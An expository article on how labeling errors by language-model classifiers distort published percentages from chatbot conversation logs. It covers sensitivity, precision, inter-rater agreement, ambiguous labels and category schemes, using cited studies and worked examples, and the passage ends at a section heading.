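# Measurement error when language models label real chatbot conversations

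## How conversation logs are turned into percentages

Companies that run chatbots, and some academic researchers, study how people use them by sorting logged conversations into categories such as work, homework or health. A collection of these logs, called a conversation corpus, can hold millions of conversations, and people read very few of them. A language model, the same kind of AI system that powers the chatbots, assigns each conversation a label, and researchers publish the percentage of conversations with each label. A language model used this way is called a classifier. It makes mistakes, such as labeling a nurse's work question about a drug as personal or missing a homework exercise that a student pasted in without comment. Statisticians call the difference between the assigned labels and the correct ones measurement error, and it carries over into the percentages.

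*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) reported that over 86% of interactions with the company's conversational AI happen outside work. Google's economists derived this figure from conversation logs, not a survey, through a series of mostly automatic steps.

### From logs to a share

Researchers first choose which logs to analyze. Google's team took 14,653,926 interactions from April 6 to April 19, 2026, across three products: the Gemini app, which is a chatbot; AI Mode, a conversational form of Google search; and the Gemini API, through which developers send requests from their own software. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a page of regularly updated ChatGPT statistics, uses a sample of messages from accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* follows 0.1% of the users who opened accounts between mid-October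 2025 and the start of May 2026.

Software then removes personal details. Google's filters remove contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information before any other processing, so any clues in those passages are unavailable in later steps.

An automated classifier then labeled each redacted interaction as work or non-work, and the 86% was calculated from those labels. In most studies of this kind, the classifier is a general-purpose language model given a prompt (written instructions with descriptions of the categories and a request to choose one). For its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) asked its model Claude specific questions about anonymized transcripts, including whether each conversation served personal, educational or work purposes.

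For finer categories, Google used more steps. Gemini models summarized each conversation, the pipeline discarded the full text, and a clustering tool grouped similar summaries, much as Anthropic's earlier Clio system does. Gemini then matched whole groups to occupations, work tasks or household activities from official US lists. The pipeline dropped any group with fewer than ten users.

The last step is to divide the number of conversations with a given label by the total, so the percentage depends on which conversations the total includes. About 87% of traffic in the Gemini app and AI Mode was non-work, while 98.8% of API traffic was work. The "over 86%" figure covers only the app and AI Mode. The API figure is probably not based on labels alone, because Iscenko and colleagues had no access to the content of paid API requests and assumed that all of them were work when calculating work shares.

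### Why language models do the labeling

The most obvious reason to label conversations with a language model is that there are so many of them. A person who spent one minute on each of Google's interactions would need about 244,000 hours, or roughly 120 years of full-time work. Models can also be faster and cheaper. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that the image-sharing platform Pinterest uses to measure the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. It reports that labeling with a language model was about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than relying on human reviewers alone.

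Privacy matters more with chatbots than with public posts because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Companies have good reason to keep staff from reading these conversations. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI ran classifiers, without human review, over the conversations of heavy voice-mode users and a control group. One classifier identified the language of each conversation, and the researchers presented results for English only. A classifier can therefore determine which conversations are included in the results before another classifier labels their content.

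### Wrong labels, chance and unusual users

Published figures for use outside work differ considerably. Google's figure is 86%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts non-work messages at more than 70% of usage. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report puts personal use of Claude's chat and Cowork products at around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. These figures would differ even if every classifier were perfect, because they cover different products, users and dates, and use different categories. For example, Anthropic counts coursework separately from personal use.

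Labeling error is a wrong label on a particular conversation. Sampling error is the chance variation in a percentage from one random sample of the same logs to another. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, and it almost disappears at the scale of company logs. In a simple random sample of ten million interactions, the usual 95% margin around a share of 86% is about 0.02 of a percentage point. Labeling error does not shrink with sample size. If a classifier labels one in ten work conversations as private, it will do so whether the sample contains a thousand conversations or ten million.

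The interval printed next to a percentage often covers only sampling error. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found that the share of conversations in which people express feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points within the same users (95% interval 12.0 to 15.3). To get the interval, they redrew users at random 10,000 times and recomputed the change each time. Every redraw reuses the same labels, so a systematic tendency to label plain requests as expressive would not widen the interval. Dobi and colleagues compute a confidence interval for sampling error and calculate the effect of label error separately.

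The percentages also depend on whose conversations are in the corpus. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited through Clickworker, a site for paid online micro-work. Two thirds of their participants were men and many were students, and the researchers say that office workers would probably show more work use. More careful labeling can't correct for that. Company logs are incomplete too. OpenAI's Signals page leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that the data likely underrepresent business and technical use. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations from five chatbot platforms, the same classifier labeled 34.2% of requests on ChatGPT and 42.8% on Grok as information seeking, so the result depends a lot on which chatbot's users a study covers.

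The percentages also depend on which dates the sample covers. Anthropic's earlier Economic Index reports each used seven days of logs. When the company began sampling every day, it found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Google's two weeks included that deadline, so its sample presumably contains more tax questions than two weeks in May would have.

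### Counting right and wrong labels

In an invented example, a classifier labels all 10,000 conversations in a corpus, so any error comes from labeling rather than sampling. Users ask for medical advice in 500 of the conversations. The classifier flags 400 of these and 190 of the other 9,500.

| | Asks for medical advice | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 400 | 190 | 590 |
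| Classifier does not flag it | 100 | 9,310 | 9,410 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of conversations with the trait that the classifier flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of conversations without the trait that it leaves unflagged, here 9,310 of 9,500, or 98%. The other 2% is the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that have the trait, here 400 of 590, or about 68%.

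True prevalence is the share of the corpus that has the trait, 5%. Apparent prevalence is the share that the classifier flags, 5.9%. A study that only counted labels would publish the apparent prevalence.

Filling in such a table requires knowing the correct label for all 10,000 conversations, so in practice researchers ask people to label a small set and treat those labels as correct. They also report the results using different measures, and the choice of measure can make a classifier look better than it is. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 97.1% in the example, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 95%.

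*ShareChat* reports 82.0% accuracy for its topic labels, based on a check of 100 English messages. Because the sample is small, that figure has a sampling error of roughly seven or eight points either way.

Precision can also mislead when it is used to judge results for a whole corpus. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of the health information people reveal to ChatGPT, reports 94.0% precision from an audit of 200 labeled cases by two of its authors. It takes this as confirmation that the pipeline is reliable for extreme privacy risks across the full corpus. Precision alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures how many of the flagged cases were correct and doesn't count the disclosures the model missed. In the table above, precision would stay at 68% even if the classifier had missed another thousand medical questions in the corpus.

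Dividing sensitivity by precision shows how far off the total is, because it gives the ratio of flagged conversations to conversations that have the trait. In the table, that ratio is 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18, the same as 5.9% divided by 5%. A classifier with the same sensitivity but a precision of only 40% would flag twice as many conversations as have the trait.

### When errors cancel

In the invented corpus, the classifier got 290 labels wrong, missing 100 medical questions and raising 190 false alarms. The apparent prevalence is off by only 0.9 percentage points because the 100 misses cancel 100 of the false alarms in the total. With 100 false alarms instead of 190, the classifier would have flagged exactly 500 conversations and the published figure would have been the correct 5%, even though a fifth of the flags were wrong and a fifth of the medical questions were missed.

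Dobi and colleagues write the relation as a formula, which in words is:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

For the table this gives 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.059. The errors cancel only when the true prevalence equals the false positive rate divided by (1 − sensitivity + false positive rate), which here is 0.02 / 0.22, or about 9.1%. The classifier overstates prevalence when the true value is below this and understates it when the true value is above. If 2,000 of the 10,000 conversations asked for medical advice, the classifier would flag 1,600 of them and 160 others, giving an estimate of 17.6% when the true figure is 20%. A classifier that gives an accurate total in one corpus therefore may not be accurate in the next.

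*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, notes that estimating how common something is does not require perfect classification, since known error rates allow a correction. But researchers cannot simply assume that errors cancel without checking which direction they run. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) used a language model to label online posts as humble, arrogant or neutral. Its agreement with human labelers was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper suggests that symmetric errors may cancel when averaged over each user's posts. However, the researchers had instructed the classifier to err on the side of "neutral", and its most frequent mistake was to label humble and arrogant posts that way. Errors that lean in one direction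 cancel only partly, at least in a count of neutral posts.

Even when the total is correct, errors in the individual labels can distort later analysis that uses them. For the four-country ChatGPT study, one author read 400 conversations drawn at random from those the classifier had labeled expressive. Few were purely emotional, and nearly all contained a request for information, advice or a task. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude that disclosure and request are hard to separate, and that people tell the chatbot about their lives to get a more specific answer. They may be right, but classifier errors could also produce this result. If the classifier often mislabeled ordinary requests as expressive, then human labelers would not have called many of the 400 conversations expressive, and we would expect to find requests in them.

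## What makes a label correct

Reference labels are the answers people give when they label a sample to check a classifier. Whether researchers are justified in treating these labels as correct depends on the trait.

### Visible and inferred traits

Some traits are visible in the text, such as whether a user writes in Portuguese or asks for code. People sometimes mislabel even these, and unclear cases need a rule, for example when a user asks in English for a translation of a Spanish letter. Once there is a rule, labelers can settle most disputes by rereading the conversation, so careful human labels are a good reference for these traits.

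A user's loneliness, emotional dependence or intent is a fact about the user, and the text shows only part of it. Someone who asks how long a painkiller stays in the blood could be a nurse, a worried parent or an athlete expecting a drug test. If ten labelers all choose "nurse", they are still guessing, and the user could correct them.

Labels for the values a chatbot expresses are difficult for another reason. Nobody has inside knowledge that could settle which label is correct. If a chatbot shortens a product title on request, its reply may express helpfulness, or it may express no value at all. The answer depends on how the researchers define expressing a value, and people who accept the same definition may still apply it differently.

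Reliability is how much labelers agree with one another, and validity is how well a label captures the trait the researchers want to measure. A rule that flags every conversation containing the word "lonely" is perfectly reliable, because everyone who applies it gets the same result. But it isn't very valid, because it misses a user who writes that nobody has called since the funeral and flags a user who wants synonyms for "lonely". *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) describes this as a tension in all text labeling, where leaving more to the reader's judgment raises validity but lowers reliability.

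### Agreement beyond chance

Reliability is the easier of the two to measure. The simplest measure is the percentage of conversations to which two labelers give the same label, but, like accuracy, that percentage is high for any rare trait. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 1,000 conversations for signs of emotional dependence. Their chance agreement is how often they would give the same label if each flagged conversations at their usual rate but ignored the content.

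| | Second labeler flags | Second labeler does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeler flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First labeler does not | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two people agree on 980 of the 1,000 conversations, or 98%. Each flags 2%, so by chance both would flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the conversations and neither would flag 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Chance agreement is therefore 96.08%, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. If the trait were common, and both people flagged 490 conversations, neither flagged another 490, and they disagreed on the remaining 20, agreement would still be 98% but kappa would be 0.96.

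The lower figure reflects a real problem, not just a quirk of rare traits. Of the 30 conversations that at least one labeler flagged, both flagged only 10. If the first labeler's answers are the reference, the second labeler's sensitivity and precision are both 50%. Yet both labelers would report that 2% of the conversations show dependence, because their disagreements cancel in the total.

Real labeling tasks show the same pattern. Nakamura and colleagues took 14 published political science studies, drew 100 texts from each, and labeled them independently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with more than two labelers. For texts about fiscal policy, the three labelers agreed 88% of the time and alpha was 0.73. For texts about the dysfunction of Western countries, a rarer label, they agreed 88.7% of the time, but alpha was only 0.39. With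 100 texts and a rare label, changing one answer can shift alpha a lot.

### From agreement to accuracy

Many studies argue that people agree with the classifier, so the classifier is accurate. The conclusion follows only if several things are true:

1. People and the classifier agree more often than chance would produce.
2. The people chose their labels independently of the classifier.
3. When people and the classifier give the same label, that label is right.
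4. Each conversation has one right label.

Kappa tests only whether agreement exceeds chance. The other three assumptions need separate evidence.

**Shared misreadings.** Human labelers and a language model read the same text, so it can mislead both. Suppose a classifier flags 100 conversations as lonely, of which 60 come from lonely people and 40 from novelists testing dialogue without saying so. Labelers who see only the text would probably flag all 100 too. If they did, agreement on these conversations would be perfect, but the classifier's precision would be 60%.

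*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared outsiders' labels with the writers' own. In the study, 123 social media users marked the emotions in 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labeled each post. Kappa between the outsiders' majority label and the writer's label ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. On average across emotions, the models found half of the cases that writers had reported, and people found fewer than a third. For both groups, only about 4 in 10 labels matched the writer's.

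The models generally agreed with one another more than the people did, but they still missed half of the emotions the authors reported. Some of that gap probably comes from the long list of overlapping emotions, since an author and a reader can see the same mood and pick different words for it. But Li and colleagues found that people who shared the author's age group, gender and race did better than people who differed on at least two of these, which suggests that readers missed something that was there. A classifier that perfectly matched the average human labeler would still have been poor at identifying the emotions the authors reported.

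**Ambiguous conversations.** When a classifier and a person disagree, the classifier may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models label the same political texts as three human coders, using the same written instructions. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the models matched a given coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66% of the time when those two disagreed. The models also disagreed with one another more on the texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much disagreement comes from unclear texts or unclear rules, and that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence.

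The first part of that conclusion is well supported. In one study, clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised agreement among the three human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64, though two weaker models did worse with the longer instructions. The second part is less well supported. The coders were the researchers themselves, who had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so the human standard was low, as they acknowledge. Readers can also disagree about a text because some of them lack the background knowledge it requires, in which case it still has a right answer.

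Comparing a classifier with people is still more informative than reporting its score alone. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. One expert labeled 320 responses, and a second expert labeled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels. The classifier's kappa with the first expert was 0.52 on what happened to the disputed claim, and the two experts' kappa was 0.54, so the classifier agreed with the first expert about as well as the second expert did. This doesn't make its labels accurate, because a kappa of only 0.54 between experts means that either they often make mistakes or many responses have no single right label.

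**Reviewers who see the answer first.** Showing reviewers the classifier's label and asking whether it looks right seems quicker. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to assign themes to 200 excerpts from community discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Some workers labeled the excerpts unaided, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

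The suggestions didn't save time, but they changed the labels. The workers' majority labels overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's when they saw no suggestions and with 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, but its average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text.

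GPT-4's suggestions also changed the percentages. Unaided workers found 4 excerpts (2% of the sample) in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while workers who saw the suggestions found 19 (9.5%). Workers who saw the suggestions also agreed with each other more, so measuring agreement, the usual check on human labels, would have made the influenced labels look better. The effect may also occur with newer models, because it depends on how people treat plausible suggestions, and a better model's mistakes may be harder to notice.

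Some of the added labels may have been right. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labeled what multilingual texts reveal about their speakers, an expert reviewed cases of disagreement and found several that the language model had identified and people had missed. One was an Italian sentence complaining that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Annotators saw the model's label only after making their own judgment, which keeps the benefit of a second opinion and still records what people think without it.

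Annotators can also check whether a label is plausible, which is an easier standard to meet than correctness. In *EmoStance* (2026), annotators judged whether an emoji that a language model had assigned to a line of dialogue was reasonable in context, and were told not to look for the speaker's true mental state. This is a fair test of plausibility, but several emojis can be plausible for the same line, so a high pass rate wouldn't show how often the model chose the best one.

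### Values expressed by Claude

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values in Claude's replies, which are almost entirely a matter of interpretation. They began with 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025. One Claude model kept the 308,210 in which the reply required subjective judgment, and another listed the values in each conversation. The researchers defined a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that appeared to influence a reply. The second model found 3,307 different values in Claude's replies, most often helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

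Six reviewers checked the labels on small sets of conversations that users had submitted as feedback.

| Label | Conversations checked | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply needs subjective judgment | 90 | 97.8% |
| Values in Claude's replies | 80 | 98.8% |
| Values that Claude states outright | 80 | 98.8% |
| Values that the user states | 80 | 93.8% |
| How Claude responds to the user's values | 80 | 90.0% |

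These figures are high, but when the reviewers checked the lists of values, they could see the model's answer and its written reasoning. They were to think of the values they would have named, check that the list covered them, and check that the reasoning read neither too much nor too little into the conversation. The New York experiment suggests that people in this position accept many labels they wouldn't have chosen. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not measure agreement among the six reviewers, so it is unclear how consistently the reviewers applied the standard.

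The more serious difficulty is that a reviewer could approve different lists of values for the same conversation. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for shorter titles for products such as artificial fruit desserts, and the classifier listed helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. A reviewer could reasonably accept that list with or without helpfulness. So the 98.8% supports the claim that the lists are sensible descriptions, but it gives much less support to the figure of 23.4% for helpfulness, which depends on how often the model includes helpfulness when it could have left it out. The researchers note that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behavior because its training emphasizes it.

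For the same conversation, the prompt limited to values Claude states outright returned "none". Both prompts scored 98.8%, so a high score doesn't show which definition is right. Similarly, one classifier labeled users as expressing values in 45.1% of the conversations, and another in 64.3%. The first counted only explicit statements and the second also counted values that users strongly implied, which probably explains much of the difference.

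The review found one error with a clear direction. When users asked Claude to write persuasive text, such as a social media post, the classifier often labeled its response as strong support for the user's values, even though Claude was only writing what it was asked to write. Strong support was the most common label for Claude's responses to users' values, at 28.2% of conversations, but the true figure is probably lower.

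### Emotional labels and what users report

Labels for users' emotional traits can be checked by asking the users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, compared automated labels with what users said about themselves. OpenAI built 25 classifiers, each a prompt with a yes-or-no question and "unsure" as a third option. Five checked a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. If a relevant theme was present, up to 20 narrower classifiers checked for specific signs. Some of these signs are visible in the text, such as whether the chatbot calls the user "honey" or "sweetie", while others require inference, such as whether the user is seeking company to relieve loneliness.

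The researchers ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. They checked each classifier against a small internal set of examples, but the paper doesn't report sensitivity, specificity or kappa for the classifiers. It presents the results as descriptive statistics, not as precise accounts of individual conversations.

Among about 400 heavy users of voice mode who had answered a survey and written mostly in English, those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had a larger share of flagged conversations, including more that showed affection or sought support. The researchers also ran a four-week trial, which 981 people completed. Participants who described themselves as lonelier at the start had more emotional signs in their conversations, and those with more social contact had fewer. The researchers saw no such pattern for participants' initial scores on emotional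 dependence and problematic use.

This is a problem because dependence and problematic use are two of the themes the classifiers were built to detect. The labels may fail to capture them, or there may have been too little dependence to detect. The companion paper on the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports an average dependence score of 1.45 after the first week, on a scale from 1 to 5. The heaviest users had more flagged conversations and reported more dependence by the end of the trial, but that could be because both rise with time spent on the chatbot.

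The match with loneliness supports a published percentage only in part, because it doesn't show that the classifier flags the right number of conversations. If a classifier flagged twice as many conversations as it should for every user, lonelier users would still have more flags than others, but the percentage would be double the true one. Self-reports are also imperfect, because people may not recognize their own dependence or may not want to admit it, and a questionnaire describes a person over weeks rather than in the one conversation being labeled. Professional judgment doesn't solve the problem, since clinicians also disagree about mental-health labels. The evidence so far doesn't justify treating the share of conversations flagged for dependence as the share in which users are dependent.

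### Disagreement as information

When labelers disagree, most studies take a majority vote and discard the minority's answers, which can remove a trait from the results entirely. Suppose 4 in 10 readers would see manipulation in each of 100 conversations, and no reader would see any in the other 900. A majority vote gives a rate of 0%, while averaging the readers' answers gives 4%. Both are valid, but the first is the share of conversations that most readers would call manipulative, and the second is the average share of readers who would see manipulation in a conversation.

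Researchers who favor an approach called perspectivism want to keep differences between labelers. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, which considers these differences but still produces one label, from a strong version, which keeps the whole distribution of answers. The case for perspectivism is strongest where more effort doesn't remove the disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on detecting sexism in Arabic dialects, cites earlier work in which readers continued to disagree about what a sentence implied as researchers collected more ratings. The choice of labelers also matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreement between pools of labelers on individual items.

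Language models can hide disagreement among people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models tend to agree with one another more than people do, even on contested subjects such as hate speech, where human disagreement is useful evidence. Requiring a single reference label for each item can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. In experiments in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), standard checks against a single label sometimes selected a model that performed as much as 34% worse than the one chosen by methods that allow for disagreement.

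Researchers also have good reasons to keep a single label. Some disagreement is noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, which researchers should fix, from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience, which they should record. Keeping every answer would include the careless ones. Researchers also can't compare a percentage with next year's unless both mean the same thing, and they can't calculate sensitivity and specificity without a reference.

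Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that researchers should decide in advance whether to ask labelers for their own views or to write down one view and ask everyone to apply it. If researchers don't decide, the labels represent neither a range of opinion nor a consistent rule. One written rule is usually better for counting what happens in chatbot conversations, because readers can then see what the percentage counts. The rule won't resolve every disagreement, since experts can differ even when they apply criminal law (*Hate Speech Criteria*, 2022).

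Nakamura and colleagues propose a way to keep the rule and report the ambiguity that remains under it. Researchers mark the conversations that are still ambiguous under the final rule, then calculate the percentage twice, first counting all of them as lacking the trait and then counting all of them as having it. In the invented example of emotional dependence, if the 20 disputed conversations are truly ambiguous, the share lies between 1% and 3%. Each labeler alone would have reported 2%, with 98% agreement to support it. To avoid reading every conversation, researchers can use disagreement among several language models to find likely ambiguous cases, then correct that estimate with human judgments on a random subset. The basic method assumes that every unambiguous conversation is labeled correctly, so errors in those labels can make the range wrong.

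## How categories and units of counting shape the results

Published percentages also depend on the labeling scheme, which consists of categories, their definitions, and rules for hard cases, such as a conversation that fits two categories or none.

A label is wrong if a careful reader applying the scheme's own definition would choose another one, so a label can be right even if readers dispute the definition. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first paper of the Anthropic Economic Index, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched conversations with Claude to occupational tasks. If a user planned her own meals, the conversation could count as a dietitian's task. That label is correct because the scheme describes the task and not the user's job, but a reader could easily take the resulting figure as the share of use that comes from dietitians. Neither a more accurate classifier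 nor human reviewers would prevent this misreading, since both would apply the same definition.

### One conversation under several schemes

In an invented conversation, a user sends three messages. She asks for a resignation letter, then complains that her manager has taken credit for her work all year, and finally asks whether her employer must pay for her unused vacation days.

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use labels single messages. In its prompts, which cipherself (2025) copied from the paper into *openai-classifier-prompts*, the model is given the earlier messages but told to label only the last one. It assigns that message one of 24 topics and labels it as Asking (seeking information or advice), Doing (requesting output such as a draft) or Expressing (neither). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also labeled the intent of each message, but then gave each conversation its most common label, dividing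 the conversation equally among the labels if they tied.

Other schemes start from the whole conversation. Handa and colleagues chose the single most relevant occupational task and one pattern of collaboration. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, labeled every matching work activity, separately for the user and the assistant. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, M365 Copilot Chat, labeled the intent of one randomly chosen message per conversation. The *ShareChat* prompt lists all the user's goals but skips purely social messages.

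| Scheme | What receives a label | Likely labels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, topic | Each message | Personal writing; relationships and personal reflection; specific information |
| OpenAI, intent | Each message | Doing; Expressing; Asking |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, intent | Conversation | One third each Doing, Expressing and Asking |
| Handa and colleagues, task | Conversation | One task, probably about writing letters |
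| Handa and colleagues, collaboration | Conversation | Delegating a task, learning, or "None" |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Conversation | Several activities for the user, such as writing and researching the law, and others for the assistant |
| Counts and colleagues, intent | One random message | Content generation, informal exchange or information inquiry |
| *ShareChat* | Each goal | Getting a letter; finding out about vacation pay |

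Correct labels can produce different rates of expressive use, depending on what is counted. If a third of the messages in every conversation were expressive but the main request was not, expressive use would be 33% when counting messages and 100% when counting conversations with at least one expressive message. It would be 0% under a scheme that recorded only the main request.

Whether a resignation letter counts as work may also depend on the prompt's definition. OpenAI's prompt gives rewriting a complaint to the human resources department as an example of work, so the letter probably qualifies. Anthropic's later prompt, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used, defines work as tasks related to the user's profession, and quitting a job is arguably not one. One of the two researchers labeled 194 conversations by hand. Compared with those labels, the classifier's most common mistake was labeling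 personal conversations as work, which it did 15 times. The researchers attribute this to personal questions written in professional language, and many resignation letters would fit that description.

### Drawing the boundaries

A fixed list of categories makes studies comparable, but it contains only the uses its designers expected. So Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also used software to group conversations by meaning, separately for each country, and had language models name the groups. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Online earning and religious questions also formed groups, although OpenAI's list has no topic for either. The researchers conclude that a global list hides local uses. That conclusion fits OpenAI's broad categories, such as Practical Guidance, better than its 24 topics, which include health and translation.

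Discovering categories also involves choices. The researchers decided by eye where to stop merging groups, aiming for about 50 topics per country, and ended up with 36 in Brazil and 53 in Pakistan. Grouping each country's conversations separately also makes countries harder to compare. Religion appeared as a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan. Yet one of the Brazilian conversations the paper describes began with a verse of scripture, so some religious questions from Brazil must have ended up under other headings.

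Counts and colleagues merged categories that a language model had derived from public ChatGPT conversations with others that product managers had chosen. Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, developed their categories by reading 1,193 conversations. They argue that earlier schemes are too general, cover only one field, or reduce conversations to narrow functions. Their scheme includes social interaction and talk about the conversation itself, which a list of tasks would omit.

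Broad categories are easier to label consistently but give less detail. Chatterji and colleagues found that Practical Guidance, Seeking Information and Writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, but these categories don't show what kind of guidance people wanted. The level of detail also affects which use appears largest. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of ChatGPT use in Brazil, the largest health group contained 9.2% of conversations, but health accounted for 17.3% after they combined related groups into themes.

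If each conversation gets only one label, the shares add up to 100%, but secondary uses disappear. Legal questions could come up in a tenth of all conversations and still have a share near zero if another request were almost always more prominent. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of patients' messages to a health chatbot, gave each message one primary label and allowed secondary labels only when the message explicitly raised another topic. Counting only the primary labels would show what messages were mainly about, but not how often each topic came up.

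Changing a category's definition can make it overlap with another. OpenAI defines Expressing as a message that requests neither information nor a task. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella redefined it as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and added "Other" for whatever remained. The message "My manager humiliated me again, so please make the letter colder" is clearly Doing under OpenAI's definition, but it fits both Doing and Expressing under the new one, so the classifier has to choose between them.

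This overlap probably explains part of a poor validation result. Compared with one author's labels, the classifier's sensitivity for Expressing was 0.78 but its precision was only 0.35, so it labeled about 2.2 times as many conversations Expressing as the author did (0.78 / 0.35). The researchers also attribute the result to messages that mix disclosure and requests, and they treat the published shares as upper bounds. Better instructions about mixed messages might raise the precision without any change to the model, but they would also change what the percentage means.

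OpenAI's topic list has an "unclear" label for messages that don't show what the user wants and an "other" label for clear requests that fit no topic. Its work classifier has neither, so it must label even a bare "Hi" as work or non-work. Anthropic's later scheme defines "personal" as anything that is neither work nor coursework, so unclear conversations tend to increase the personal share.

Researchers who allow an "unclear" label must decide whether to count those conversations in the total. If 300 of 1,000 conversations are about coding and 200 are unclear, coding is 30% of all conversations but 37.5% of those with a clear topic.

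A missing category can also make the chatbot appear to have failed. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used a classifier to decide whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. When people checked conversations labeled "incomplete", they found many in which the user had no concrete task and had only said something like "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore interpret the label mainly as a sign of whether the user had a definite task.

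### Conversations, messages, users and time

Suppose one user has nine coding conversations, and nine other users each have one conversation asking for advice. Each coding conversation takes half an hour and contains 20 messages, while each advice conversation takes five minutes and contains two.

| Unit | Coding | Advice | Coding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Conversations | 9 | 9 | 50% |
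| Minutes | 270 | 45 | 86% |
| Messages | 180 | 18 | 91% |

Even though every label here is correct, the share of coding ranges from 10% to 91%. Counting users shows how many people use chatbots for coding, while the share of time better indicates how much of their day it takes up. Time is hard to measure from logs because they record when a message arrived, but not whether the user then read the reply or did something else.

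When a study counts conversations rather than users, the habits of heavy users can have a large effect on the percentages. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's corpus, the median user had 60 conversations, but the average was 162, and a quarter of users had 193 or more.

The unit of counting doesn't always matter. Handa and colleagues worried that programmers might open many short conversations while debugging, so they counted accounts as well as conversations. The shares of the broad occupational categories barely changed. This is good evidence that those shares don't depend much on the unit, but the comparison didn't cover the split between automation and augmentation.

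Sampling can change the unit of counting even when the reported results don't mention it. When researchers sample messages at random, a conversation with 50 messages has 50 times the weight of a conversation with one. Counts and colleagues drew one message from each conversation, which gave every conversation equal weight. A comparison of their results with OpenAI's message shares therefore partly reflects the difference in units.

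### Occupational tasks in Claude conversations

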